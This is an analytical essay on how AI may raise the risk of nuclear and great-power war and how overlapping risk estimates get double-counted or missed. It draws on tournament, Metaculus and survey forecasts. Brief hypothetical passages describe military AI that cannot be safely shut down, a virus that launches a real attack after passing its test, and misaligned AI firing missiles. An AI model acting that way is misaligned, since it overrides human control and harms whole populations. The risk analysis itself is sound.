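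Model A's result depends heavily on its last factor, the success of de-escalation. Suppose there are 20 relevant smaller wars in a decade, great powers take opposing sides in 25% of them, 20% of those escalate, and de-escalation works 95% of the time. The model then gives 0.05 great-power wars per decade. If AI raised the chance of escalation from 20% to 22%, the rate would rise to only 0.055. If AI lowered the success of de-escalation from 95% to 90%, the rate would double to 0.1.

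Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War fits this picture. It produced dozens of proxy wars but, by their count, no great-power war. They attribute that absence to successful crisis management, not to a lack of danger. American warning systems alone produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. The count of zero is debatable, since Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea. It is also weak evidence about the rate of great-power war. With the invented numbers above, the probability of forty years without such a war would be about 82%, and at twice the rate it would still be about 67%.

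The paper's findings are qualitative. The table gives its assessments of how each step will change as AI advances.

| Step | How AI could affect it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers join on opposing sides (Model A) | Makes support for a proxy cheaper and easier to deny | Likely to increase |
| Their involvement escalates (Model A) | Autonomous weapons hit the wrong target; leaders have less time | Likely to increase |
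| De-escalation works (Model A) | False information makes it harder to negotiate | Somewhat likely to get worse |
| Smaller wars damage political relations (Model B) | Fabricated media make it harder to establish who did what | Likely to increase |
| Smaller wars speed up an arms race (Model B) | States test AI weapons in combat and rivals copy them | Somewhat likely to increase |

"Likely" here describes confidence that a step will change in the stated direction, not the size of the change. For proxy wars, the overall increase may be small, according to the paper. AI could also improve early warning and crisis communication, and a great power that can deny its role in a proxy war can back down without embarrassment. The arms-race step is even less certain. Ukraine's Avengers system, which uses AI to flag about 12,000 Russian targets a week, shows how quickly military AI can develop during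 a war. But cheap drones have also led to heavy losses in large armoured attacks, and if AI favours the defender, it may discourage great powers from attacking each other.

These findings can't be used to estimate AI's share of war risk. The paper doesn't estimate the risk of great-power war, and its main subject is the effect of additional smaller wars in a world with advancing AI. Estimating AI's share would require holding the smaller wars constant and varying AI.

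Kempkey and colleagues also warn against treating their pathways as independent, because five factors recur across them: the quality of information, the time leaders have, how threatened great powers feel, the spread of AI capabilities, and the weakening of international norms. Suppose one analyst uses Model A and finds that AI adds 3 points to the risk of war, 2 of them from false information. Another uses Model B and also finds 3 points, including the same 2. Adding the results gives 6 points, but AI adds only 4. Pathways can also reinforce one another, which makes a simple sum too low. The paper does not estimate which error is larger.

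### War can make AI more dangerous

War may also increase the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a war between great powers could do this even if the war itself was unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies requires cooperation between states and between AI laboratories. War, or even much worse relations, could end that cooperation and increase the pressure to develop AI quickly.

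McAleese's other estimates suggest how large the effect might be. He guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. If so, a war that brought superintelligent AI forward by three years would add about three percentage points of risk, roughly thirty times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. This is only an illustration, since McAleese called his estimates very uncertain and did not apply them to war.

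Kempkey and colleagues describe how the effect might arise, again for smaller wars. An army under pressure may deploy AI systems before anyone has tested them properly, and may give them more information and authority, especially if it is short of trained people. If a system then behaves dangerously in a war zone, outsiders may not notice, and may have no safe way to shut it down. The same reasons seem to apply to great powers, which have more capable AI and more to lose.

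Each step is open to doubt. Commanders may want weapons that behave predictably, and so may be more careful in wartime. Making systems safer may turn out to reduce their performance only slightly. Peacetime competition between companies and governments may already create so much pressure that a war would add little. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses and gives no numbers for it.

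The threat of war alone could lead governments to break an agreement on AI that they had signed. As 80,000 Hours points out, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but continued to develop them for decades because it wanted a military advantage.

A nuclear war could instead delay AI by destroying data centres, chip factories and the economies that pay for them. Ord explained his 10% for unaligned AI to Wiblin and colleagues as a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within a century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. Suppose a war raised the chance of losing control to 30% because the survivors no longer cooperated. The overall risk would rise to 12% if the war also lowered the chance of building such an AI to 40%, but fall to 9% if it lowered that chance to 30%. It isn't obvious which is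 more realistic, but a limited war that left most of the industry intact would probably be worse for AI risk than one that destroyed it.

Some of this effect may already be included in estimates of AI risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's remark that the builders of an AI system may be pursuing goals "such as winning wars or maximising profits". It is unclear whether his 10% estimate for AI covers disasters that begin this way. If it does, some of the same risk is counted in both the AI figure and war's contribution.

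### When AI's share and war's share overlap

If AI contributes to war and war contributes to AI risk, AI's share of war risk and war's share of AI risk can both include the same catastrophe. For example, an AI race could lead to a war in which one side gives an AI system powers that nobody can take back.

Suppose an AI race raises the chance of a great-power war from 20% to 30%, and the chance that people later lose control of AI permanently is 15% after a war and 5% without one. To keep the example simple, the race affects loss of control only by making war more likely, although in reality it would probably also lead developers to neglect safety.

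| World | Chance of war | Chance of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Race, and war possible | 30% | 8% |
| No race, but war still possible | 20% | 7% |
| Race, but no war | 0% | 5% |

AI's share of war risk is (30 − 20) / 30, or a third. War's share of the risk of losing control is (8 − 5) / 8, or 38%. Both figures are correct, but they overlap, because 1 of the 3 points that war adds to the risk of losing control comes from wars that would not have happened without the race. Adding 1 point for the race to 3 for war counts that point twice and gives a total of 4, although preventing both the race and the war would remove only 3.

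### Dating the causes

The example works only because the race comes before the war and the loss of control comes after it. Without that order, the reasoning would be circular, and it would be unclear what had caused what. Removing AI would make war less likely, which would make AI safer, which would make war less likely again.

Giving each variable a date removes the circle, since a later event can't affect an earlier one. Rivalry in 2027 can affect both AI in 2030 and war in 2035. AI in 2030 can also affect war in 2035, which can in turn affect AI in 2037. AI in 2030 and AI in 2037 are separate variables.

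The two shares then come from different comparisons:

- For AI's share of war risk, the analyst compares P(war in 2035) with P(war in 2035 | do(no AI race in 2030)). Rivalry in 2027 stays as it was, and everything after 2030 can change.
- For war's share of AI risk, the analyst compares P(loss of control in 2037) with P(loss of control in 2037 | do(no war in 2035)). Rivalry in 2027 and AI in 2030 both stay as they were.

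Assigning dates to the events removes the circularity, but the two comparisons still overlap. For example, both include a future in which a race in 2030 leads to a war in 2035 and then to a loss of control in 2037.

The answer also depends on the dates chosen. Starting in 2027 leaves out any hostility that AI caused before then. That is reasonable for a government deciding what to do in 2027, but a historian assigning responsibility would need to start earlier. Analyzing a crisis in which AI and military decisions affect each other within hours would require dates much closer together.

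A state could start a preventive war in 2029 because it fears the AI that its rival will have in 2035. The cause would be the state's belief in 2029, not the later AI, so an estimate of AI's share of the risk should include what leaders expect of AI as well as what it can already do.

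## How AI-caused nuclear war gets counted twice

Overlapping shares like these cause an error only when someone adds them. That is easy to do with AI and nuclear war, because different specialists often estimate the two risks, and both groups have good reason to count a nuclear war that AI helped cause.

### The same six wars on two lists

Suppose the chance of nuclear war over some period is 12% and would be half as high without AI, as in the example of the two rivals. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an AI takeover without a nuclear war. The table shows what this means for 100 possible futures.

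| What happens | Futures |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war that would not have happened without AI | 6 |
| Nuclear war that would have happened anyway | 6 |
| AI takeover without a nuclear war | 10 |
| None of these | 78 |

A nuclear specialist who lists every nuclear war reports a risk of 12%. An AI specialist who lists every catastrophe that AI causes reports 16%, which is the 10 takeovers plus 6 of the wars. Both figures are correct, but a foundation that adds them counts those 6 wars twice and gets 28%, although only 22 of the 100 futures contain a catastrophe.

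To combine two overlapping risks, one adds them and then subtracts the overlap. If A is an AI catastrophe and B is a nuclear war:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 16% + 12% − 6% = 22%

Both lists have to cover the same period and use the same threshold for a catastrophe. The example also assumes that no future contains both an AI takeover and an unrelated nuclear war. If a takeover happened in 1 of the 6 futures where war would have happened anyway, the AI figure would be 17% and the overlap 7%, but the total would still be 22%.

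Subtracting AI's counterfactual share also assumes that AI never prevents a nuclear war. In the earlier case where AI caused 8 of the 12 wars and prevented 2 others, that share would be the net 6 points, but the overlap would be 8 points because all 8 wars would be on both lists.

Multiplying the chances of escaping each risk doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes the risks are independent. It gives a chance of escaping both of 88% × 84%, or about 74%, which leaves a risk of 26%. If the risks were independent, they would coincide in only 1.9% of futures, but in the example they coincide in 6%, because AI causes some of the wars.

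The error carries over into anything calculated from the total. If each nuclear war killed fifty million people, the 6 wars that depend on AI would account for 3 million expected deaths, but the foundation would count 6 million.

The double counting grows if someone also lists great-power wars and treats even a conventional one as a catastrophe. Of the 6 nuclear wars that depend on AI, 5 start as great-power wars, as do 4 of the other 6 nuclear wars. Another 10 futures contain a great-power war but no nuclear war or takeover. The war list then totals 19%, and the three lists add up to 47%. Subtracting the overlap between each pair of lists (6, 5 and 9 points) gives 27%, which is too low because it leaves out the 5 wars that are on all three lists. Adding those back gives the true total of 32%.

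Listing the same war under two headings is a problem only if someone gives each heading a probability and adds them up. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) reasonably names weapons of mass destruction and the military use of AI as separate dangers, and describes all its risks as deeply interconnected.

### When each list leaves the war to the other

The opposite error, leaving nuclear wars that depend on AI off both lists, is just as easy to make. An AI specialist might list only takeovers, thinking that nuclear war is a subject for nuclear specialists. A nuclear specialist might estimate the risk from the historical record and leave new technology to the AI list. The two lists would then show 10% and 6%, for a total of 16%, and omit the 6 wars that depend on AI.

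Forecasters could make the nuclear half of this error without deciding to leave AI out. They often start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, the most common base rate for nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the tournament's threshold. Other forecasters used one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. The kinds of AI that now worry specialists were absent for almost all of those years, so anyone who projects the record forward without adjusting it leaves out most of the risk AI might add.

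A total doesn't show whether some wars were counted twice or left out. For the same 100 futures, two lists could add up to 28%, 16% or anything in between, depending on how many of the 6 wars each one includes. The simplest check is to describe a single case, such as the Taiwan war, and ask the people who made each list whether it belongs on theirs. The sum is too high if both say yes and too low if both say no.

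### What Ord meant by "unaligned AI"

Toby Ord put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird asks what the first figure covers, and suggests five kinds of AI catastrophe that it might include:

- AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want.
- Systems that are trying, but make a catastrophic mistake.
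- Systems that serve their operators faithfully and harm everyone else.
- Systems that follow the values people think they have, which turn out to be the wrong ones.
- Systems with no aims of their own that create structural risks, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Most of the wars discussed so far belong under the last heading. Ord mostly discusses the first, but he also mentions other threats, and Aird can't tell whether the 1 in 10 includes them. Aird suggests that Ord may have meant the estimate to cover all five kinds, or only some of them. If only some, Ord may have thought the rest negligible, or he may have thought them important but not estimated them.

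On the first reading, a nuclear war caused by AI could be counted in both of Ord's figures. On the third, it might be counted in neither, unless Ord allowed for AI when he estimated nuclear risk. Aird thinks each of the first four kinds may matter a good deal, and is less sure about structural risks.

Whether Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war overlap makes almost no difference to his total. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller risk, so at most the 0.1 percentage points for nuclear war could be counted twice, compared with 10 points for AI. Undercounting has no such limit, because a risk missing from both estimates could be any size. Overlap matters more for non-existential catastrophes, where estimates for AI and nuclear war are much closer together.

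### Two questions that one war could satisfy

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) has some of the most carefully worded questions on these risks. Over four months, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events in the near future.

For nuclear weapons, the organisers asked about incidents that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Deaths count if they would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before. One way to apply this but-for test is to imagine that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. Deaths from nuclear winter count too. The test does not depend on why anyone fired the weapons, so a war that AI caused would count like any other.

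The AI extinction question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause" humanity to die out or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The AI catastrophe question used the same 10% threshold as the nuclear one. The ordinary meaning of "cause" doesn't rule out a nuclear war. The Taiwan war, with fifty million deaths, would be too small for either catastrophe question. A version that killed a billion people could satisfy both, because those people would have lived if the weapons had failed or if AI hadn't convinced one government that its submarines were exposed.

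A one-year limit would matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A state might build extra missiles in 2030 because it feared AI-assisted tracking, then fire them in 2036 in a crisis unrelated to AI. If the limit applied to AI as well, AI would fail the test that the weapons passed, even if the extra missiles doubled the number of deaths.

Forecasters treated nuclear war as one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, lists nuclear weapons among the mechanisms that teams discussed under the AI question. One team argued that armed forces tend to adopt technology they don't understand, so the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was growing. In another team's scenario, people train a military computer virus to take over control systems and start a nuclear war, and after passing its test, the virus decides to prove itself in a real attack. A third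 team pointed out that AI might make a nuclear first strike harder.

Teams answering the nuclear question also named the effect of transformative AI as one of their uncertainties. Some forecasters may therefore have included the same war in both answers. The written arguments don't show how much weight anyone gave this effect, so they can't be used to estimate the overlap.

### Why the tournament's totals don't settle the matter

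The superforecasters also estimated the risk of catastrophe from any cause. The organisers asked for this figure separately instead of adding up the estimates for individual causes, so it could help check for double counting. The table gives the median, or middle, forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within 5 years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) |
|---|---|---|
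| Biological | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 0.074% |
| Non-anthropogenic (natural hazards such as asteroids) | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

In both columns, the rows add up to less than the total. This doesn't rule out double counting, which would raise the sum of the rows, because the total also covers causes that have no row, such as extreme climate change or a huge conventional war. For example, the figures for catastrophe are consistent with those causes adding about 3 points and AI and nuclear war overlapping by 2 points.

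The median forecasts for each risk also don't have to add up to the median forecast for total risk, even when every forecaster is consistent. In this invented case, three people each believe that AI and nuclear war are the only risks and that they never overlap.

| | Nuclear | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Third forecaster | 9% | 2% | 11% |
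| Median | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The medians for the two risks add up to 4%, but the median total is 10%. The median total can also be lower than the sum of the medians. If one person gives 5% to each risk, another gives 5% only to nuclear war and a third gives 5% only to AI, both medians are 5% and the median total is also 5%. A gap between the sum and the total is therefore poor evidence of either double counting or undercounting. It would be better to compare each forecaster's answers separately.

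The biological row adds another difficulty because its 1.8% is the sum of two medians, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. The organisers also asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, which most but not all participants answered.

Given only the AI and nuclear medians, the chance of a catastrophe from either could be anywhere from 4% to 6.13%. The low end assumes that every AI catastrophe is also a nuclear one and the high end assumes that none is, and neither assumption is believable.

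The range is wider if each figure comes from specialists in that field. AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe, and nuclear experts gave 8% for a nuclear one, so the combined risk could be anywhere from 12% to 20%. The two groups may also differ in how pessimistic they are in general, in which case the sum of their figures would partly reflect that difference. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

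A newer survey shows how much AI's share of risk can depend on whether people count a war as an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes its question as covering catastrophes "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" catastrophes in others. For a future with rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Experts who gave higher shares tended to argue that AI was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while those who gave lower shares treated the main non-AI dangers as separate.

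These experts may disagree partly about definitions. Two experts could agree about all 100 futures in the example and still give different shares for AI. One would get 73% (16 of the 22 catastrophes) by counting the nuclear wars that depend on AI as well as takeovers, and the other would get 45% (10 of 22) by counting only takeovers.

### Forecasts that add up to 132%

The *Ragnarök Question Series* is hosted on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Most of its questions have the same form: if a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to nuclear war, or AI, or some other cause? A catastrophe here means the human population falls by at least 10% within five years. The table compares one saved set of forecasts with the latest available figures, which date from late 2024 to mid-2026.

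| Cause | Saved set | Latest available |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 34% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22% |
| Other risks | 21% | 20.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 11% | |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 3% |
| Subtotal | 105% | 80.6% |
| Biotechnology, including engineered pandemics | 27% | |
| Total | 132% | |

The figures in the saved set add up to more than 100% even without biotechnology. The latest figures for five causes add up to 80.6%. Adding natural pandemics and biotechnology would bring that total above 100% too, unless those two together had fallen from 38% to below 20%.

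Overlap could explain some of the excess. *Probability of AI caused disaster* quotes the definition of an AI failure as a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The word "principally" probably excludes a war in which AI was one cause among many, but not a war that an AI system started by itself, which most people would also attribute to nuclear war. There could also be more than one catastrophe, such as a nuclear war in one decade and an engineered pandemic in another.

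But overlap between AI and nuclear war can't account for all of the excess over 100%. Even if every nuclear catastrophe were also an AI failure, removing the overlap would lower the saved set's total by only 30 points, to 102%. The rest would have to come from other overlaps, such as pandemics that AI helped to engineer, or from forecasters who never compared their answers.

Poor coordination between the forecasts seems a better explanation for most of the excess. Nothing on Metaculus makes the answers add up to 100%, and different people answer each question. The latest AI figure comes from 468 forecasters, while the figure for other risks comes from only 30. Opinions also vary widely. An earlier snapshot gave a range of 10% to 66.6% for AI, around a central forecast of 30%.

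Metaculus also had separate questions on the chance of each kind of catastrophe by 2100, and the forecasts support the same conclusion. In September 2023 they were 6.16% for AI, 2.86% for nuclear war and 0.00% for climate change or geoengineering, and all the causes together came to about 13%. If climate change were behind 6% of catastrophes, its own figure should have been around 0.8%, and overlap between causes could not reduce that to zero. The separate forecasts gave more weight to people with good records, which may explain part of the difference, but the two sets of answers look inconsistent.

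The Ragnarök totals are therefore weak evidence that forecasters count AI-caused nuclear war twice, but better evidence that one shouldn't treat an AI figure from one question and a nuclear figure from another as parts of the same total.

Lists of only AI risks can have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, covers 24 risks. Even assuming practical safety measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them, including "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Those figures add up to more than 145%. They could all be correct, because several catastrophes can happen in the same future and a single catastrophe can fall under more than one heading. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a nuclear command network would fit both headings quoted above.

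### Assigning each war to its last cause

The simplest way to avoid counting a war twice is to classify each catastrophe by what killed the victims. All 12 nuclear wars then go on the nuclear list and the 10 takeovers go on the AI list, which gives the correct total of 22%. This rule is also the easiest to apply after the event, because people can usually agree on the cause of death.

The rule still needs some interpretation, because most victims of a nuclear war might starve, and a strict reading would count them as famine deaths. The tournament's but-for test avoids this by counting deaths from nuclear winter as nuclear deaths.

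The larger drawback is that the AI figure omits AI's part in the 6 wars. A reader who looks up AI finds 10% and can't tell that the nuclear figure would be half as large without AI. The rule is especially odd when a misaligned AI fires the missiles itself, because the catastrophe still counts only as nuclear war.

### Assigning each war to its first cause

The reverse rule puts a war under whatever started the chain of events. If AI counts as the start of the 6 wars that depend on it, the AI list shows 16%, the nuclear list shows 6%, and the total is again 22%. This makes AI's role visible but hides the weapons' role. Someone deciding whether to support arms reductions would see a nuclear risk of 6%, although a nuclear war happens in 12 futures.

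It is also hard to say where a causal chain starts. On the simplest reading of the earlier example, 5 of the 6 wars that depend on the AI race also depend on the territorial dispute over Taiwan. The dispute is older than the race, so a strict analyst would attribute those 5 wars to the dispute, and the AI figure would fall from 16% to 11%. A historian could trace them back further, to the Chinese civil war.

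Doctors use a version of this rule when they certify deaths. The underlying cause is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death, so if HIV infection leads to fatal tuberculosis, statisticians normally count the death under HIV. The rule works because it has an agreed stopping point, which risk analysts don't have for wars. Only diseases, injuries and the circumstances of an injury can be underlying causes of death, so nobody traces the death back to the patient's poverty or the history of the virus.

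### Using separate classes

A third approach is to give the overlap its own class. The example would then have 10% for AI only, 6% for nuclear war only and 6% for both. These figures can be added without double counting. They also preserve more information than any other single list, because a reader can work out both original figures from them, 16% for everything that involves AI and 12% for everything that involves nuclear war.

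However, somebody has to decide what belongs in the "both" class and estimate its size. If any use of AI is enough, the class will include almost every future war between major powers, because their armed forces already use AI to process satellite images. If it includes only wars that an AI system starts by itself, it may be nearly empty. The but-for test is a reasonable compromise, but it requires a judgement about what would have happened without AI, and that judgement depends on which comparison world is used.

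The number of classes also grows quickly with the number of causes. Two overlapping causes require three classes, three causes require seven, and ten require 1,023. This approach is practical for AI and nuclear war, and perhaps for great-power war, but not for a full list of the world's dangers.

### Keeping two lists

The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project, estimates how many deaths are due to each cause and, separately, to each risk factor. It assigns each death exactly one cause, so the deaths from all causes add up to the total. A death can have several risk factors, or none that the study measures. For example, a fatal heart attack might be partly due to smoking, high blood pressure and poor diet. Because the same death can count towards several risk factors, the deaths attributed to each can add up to more than the total. The researchers therefore estimate the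 combined effect of several risk factors separately instead of adding the individual figures.

In the example, the first list would have nuclear war at 12% and AI takeover at 10%, for a total of 22%. The second would show how much each risk factor contributes to the risks in the first. AI would account for 6 of the 12 percentage points for nuclear war and the territorial dispute for 9, but these two figures are not meant to be added.

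Unlike tobacco, AI is listed as both a cause and a risk factor, so diabetes and high blood sugar are a closer comparison. The study treats diabetes as a cause of death, and high blood sugar as a risk factor that also contributes to deaths from heart disease and stroke. Someone who wants the full effect of AI can likewise add the 6 points of nuclear risk to the 10 points for takeovers. This counts nothing twice, because the takeovers in the example happen only in futures without a nuclear war.

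One drawback of this approach is that it doesn't produce a single ranking of AI, nuclear war and territorial disputes. Another is that readers may add up the second list despite any warning, or add an entry from it to one from the first. A newspaper that added "nuclear war, 12%" to "everything due to AI, 16%" would get 28% again.

| Rule | AI | Nuclear war | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last cause | 10% | 12% | AI's part in nuclear wars |
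| First cause | 16% | 6% | The weapons' part in wars that AI sets off |
| Separate classes | 10% AI only | 6% nuclear only, plus 6% both | Simplicity, especially with many causes |
| Two lists | 10% as a direct risk, 6 points as a risk factor | 12% | A single ranking |

Two lists seem best for most purposes, because they keep the nuclear figure intact and also show AI's contribution to it. The overlap still has to be estimated, but forecasters don't have to estimate it directly. A survey could ask each person for the chance of an AI catastrophe, the chance of a nuclear one and the chance of at least one of the two. It would have to state whether the first answer should include a nuclear war caused by AI. The overlap is the sum of the first two answers minus the third, so someone who answered 16%, 12% and 22% would have put it at 6%. A question about catastrophe from any cause, like the one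 in the 2022 tournament, can't replace the third question, because its answer also includes pandemics, asteroids and other causes.

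## What existing forecasts say about AI's share

Most of the probabilities used so far to explain AI's share were invented. There are real forecasts of nuclear war and of AI catastrophes, but there doesn't appear to be a published expert estimate of how much of the probability of nuclear war is due to AI. The closest figure, from a 2024 survey on nuclear weapons, is an estimate of the effect of a single AI policy.

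### The 2024 survey of nuclear risk

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 110 specialists in nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters. Their main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median forecast was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. The hypothetical Taiwan war, with fifty million deaths, would count, but a single nuclear explosion on a battlefield probably wouldn't.

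Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an even wider spread from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest.

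It is hard to say which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions settled within about six months, and nobody has a long record of forecasting rare events two decades ahead. The experts needed experience in nuclear weapons policy but did not need any in AI, and few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe.

The forecasts also date from March to August 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. No newer version seems to exist. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* repeats the 5% and 1%, but it is an undated seminar page for an article that appears to use the same survey.

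### What the AI policy would do

Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how much each of six policies would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought the policy called "AI risk assessment" would cut the risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. These are estimates of the policy's effect, which is different from AI's share of the risk.

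Under the policy, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would first agree on how to assess the risks of using AI in their nuclear command, control and communications systems. The assessment would cover the AI itself, including its error rate and vulnerability to cyberattack, and its role, including how important the task is and how much autonomy the system has. The five states would then agree to a moratorium on uses they all considered too dangerous. They would also start talks about AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command.

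The policy is explicitly narrower than a moratorium on all AI in nuclear command. The five states would decide for themselves which uses were high-risk, and a moratorium on only some uses would count as implementation. Of the earlier comparison worlds, this is much closer to "AI with safeguards" than to "no AI".

The policy deals mainly with errors in early warning and bad advice to leaders, so most of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war would remain. It wouldn't stop a race, prevent an attack on a rival's data centres, make submarines harder to find or keep fabricated videos out of a crisis. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel wouldn't have to do anything, although participants thought the risk was spread fairly evenly across regions, including South Asia, the Korean Peninsula and the Middle East.

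AI's whole share need not be larger than 20% either. AI could lower the risk in other ways, for example by making early warning more accurate, and its net share could then be smaller than the effect of banning its most dangerous uses. The policy could also work partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Five rival governments might understand one another better if they had to discuss how their command systems might fail, and that would be an effect of the policy but not part of the risk that AI had created.

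Most participants thought AI in nuclear command was dangerous enough for the policy to help. Among experts, 78% expected the policy to reduce the risk, 22% expected no effect and none expected it to increase the risk. They disagreed about the size of the reduction, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 4% to 40%.

### Six policies that overlap, or seem to

Williams and colleagues also asked about the other five policies and about the effect of having all six in force, so their results offer a rare chance to compare separate effects with a joint one. The table gives the median reductions, first as a percentage of each person's own forecast and then in percentage points.

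| Policy | Experts | Experts, points | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 0.85 | 15% | 0.10 |
| Reviews by each nuclear-armed state of how a launch could happen by mistake | 20% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.10 |
| AI risk assessment and moratorium | 20% | 0.50 | 7% | 0.04 |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the nuclear test ban | 10% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 |
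| The US president can no longer order a launch alone | 10% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.02 |
| Treaty against making new material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.01 |
| Sum of the six | 94% | 2.01 | 43% | 0.28 |
| Six percentages multiplied | 65% | | 36% | |
| All six together, asked separately | 50% | 2.00 | 42% | 0.30 |

The experts' estimates of how much each of the six policies would reduce the risk add up to 94%, but they expected all six together to reduce it by only 50%. Separate reductions can't in general be added, because a seventh policy that cut the risk by 10% would bring the total to 104%, which is more than the whole risk.

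Multiplying is more sensible because it assumes that each policy removes its percentage of whatever risk the others leave. For the experts, the remaining risk would be 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.91, or about 35% of the original, a cut of about 65%. The experts estimated an even smaller cut for the package.

One explanation is that the policies would prevent some of the same wars. Suppose an AI warning system is likely to report an attack that isn't happening. The moratorium could keep the system out of service, a review could find the fault, or a call between two leaders could clear up the mistake. Any one of these would be enough to prevent a war, so the separate figures count that war more than once. A few experts doubted the package for a different reason, because they thought so many changes at once would be destabilising and raise the risk.

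The columns in percentage points, however, suggest almost no overlap, since the experts' six separate reductions add up to 2.01 points and their figure for the package is 2 points. For any one consistent person, the two kinds of column would agree, because a reduction in points is the percentage reduction multiplied by that person's total forecast. They disagree here because each figure is a median, and medians need not combine the way one person's figures do, as with the totals from the 2022 tournament. For example, the experts' median reduction from the AI policy is 20%, and 20% of their median forecast of 5% is 1 point, but their median reduction in points is 0.5.

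So the gap between 94% and 50% is weaker evidence that the policies overlap than it looks. The same caution applies to the superforecasters' 43% and 42%, which seem to show almost no overlap. Only each respondent's own answers could show how much the policies overlap.

In the table, experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was five times as likely as superforecasters did, but the two groups were much closer on the proportion of the risk that the six policies could remove. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to estimate shares, because people who disagree about the total risk may still be able to agree roughly on a share of it. The groups were further apart on AI, where the experts' 20% was almost three times the superforecasters' 7%.

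### Forecasts that depend on an event

An earlier round of the same survey asked about events instead of policies. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030, and how likely a nuclear catastrophe would be if the event happened and if it didn't. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance, and would multiply the forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if the invasion happened.

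These numbers are enough to calculate something that looks like the invasion's share of the risk. If the overall risk is 5%, the risk with an invasion is 11.5%. The risk without one is then:

(5% − 25% × 11.5%) / 75% = 2.8%

That would make the invasion's share (5 − 2.8) / 5, or about 43%. Adding the shares calculated the same way for the other six conflicts in the survey, such as a war between India and Pakistan, brings the total to 104%.

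Williams and colleagues warn against reading such changes as causal effects. An invasion would be dangerous in itself, but it would also reveal that relations between China and the United States were worse than people thought. Preventing the invasion wouldn't necessarily repair those relations, so it might remove less than 43% of the risk. The same distinction separates P(war | no race) from P(war | do(no race)). The calculation also combines medians from different groups, since only 36 experts gave usable answers about Taiwan.

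For the six policies, however, participants were told to count only causal effects. If they managed to do so, the 20% for the AI policy is closer to a counterfactual estimate than any of the figures for events.

One of the events participants considered bears directly on AI. In it, a panel of experts concludes in 2030 that better tracking has made American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines significantly less reliable for retaliation. The median participant would not change their forecast of nuclear catastrophe at all in response, although many writers on AI and nuclear war treat this as one of the most dangerous possibilities. This result is some evidence against giving this route a large weight, but it isn't conclusive. The median can be no change even if a sizeable minority expect a large increase, and participants who did expect a change disagreed about its direction.

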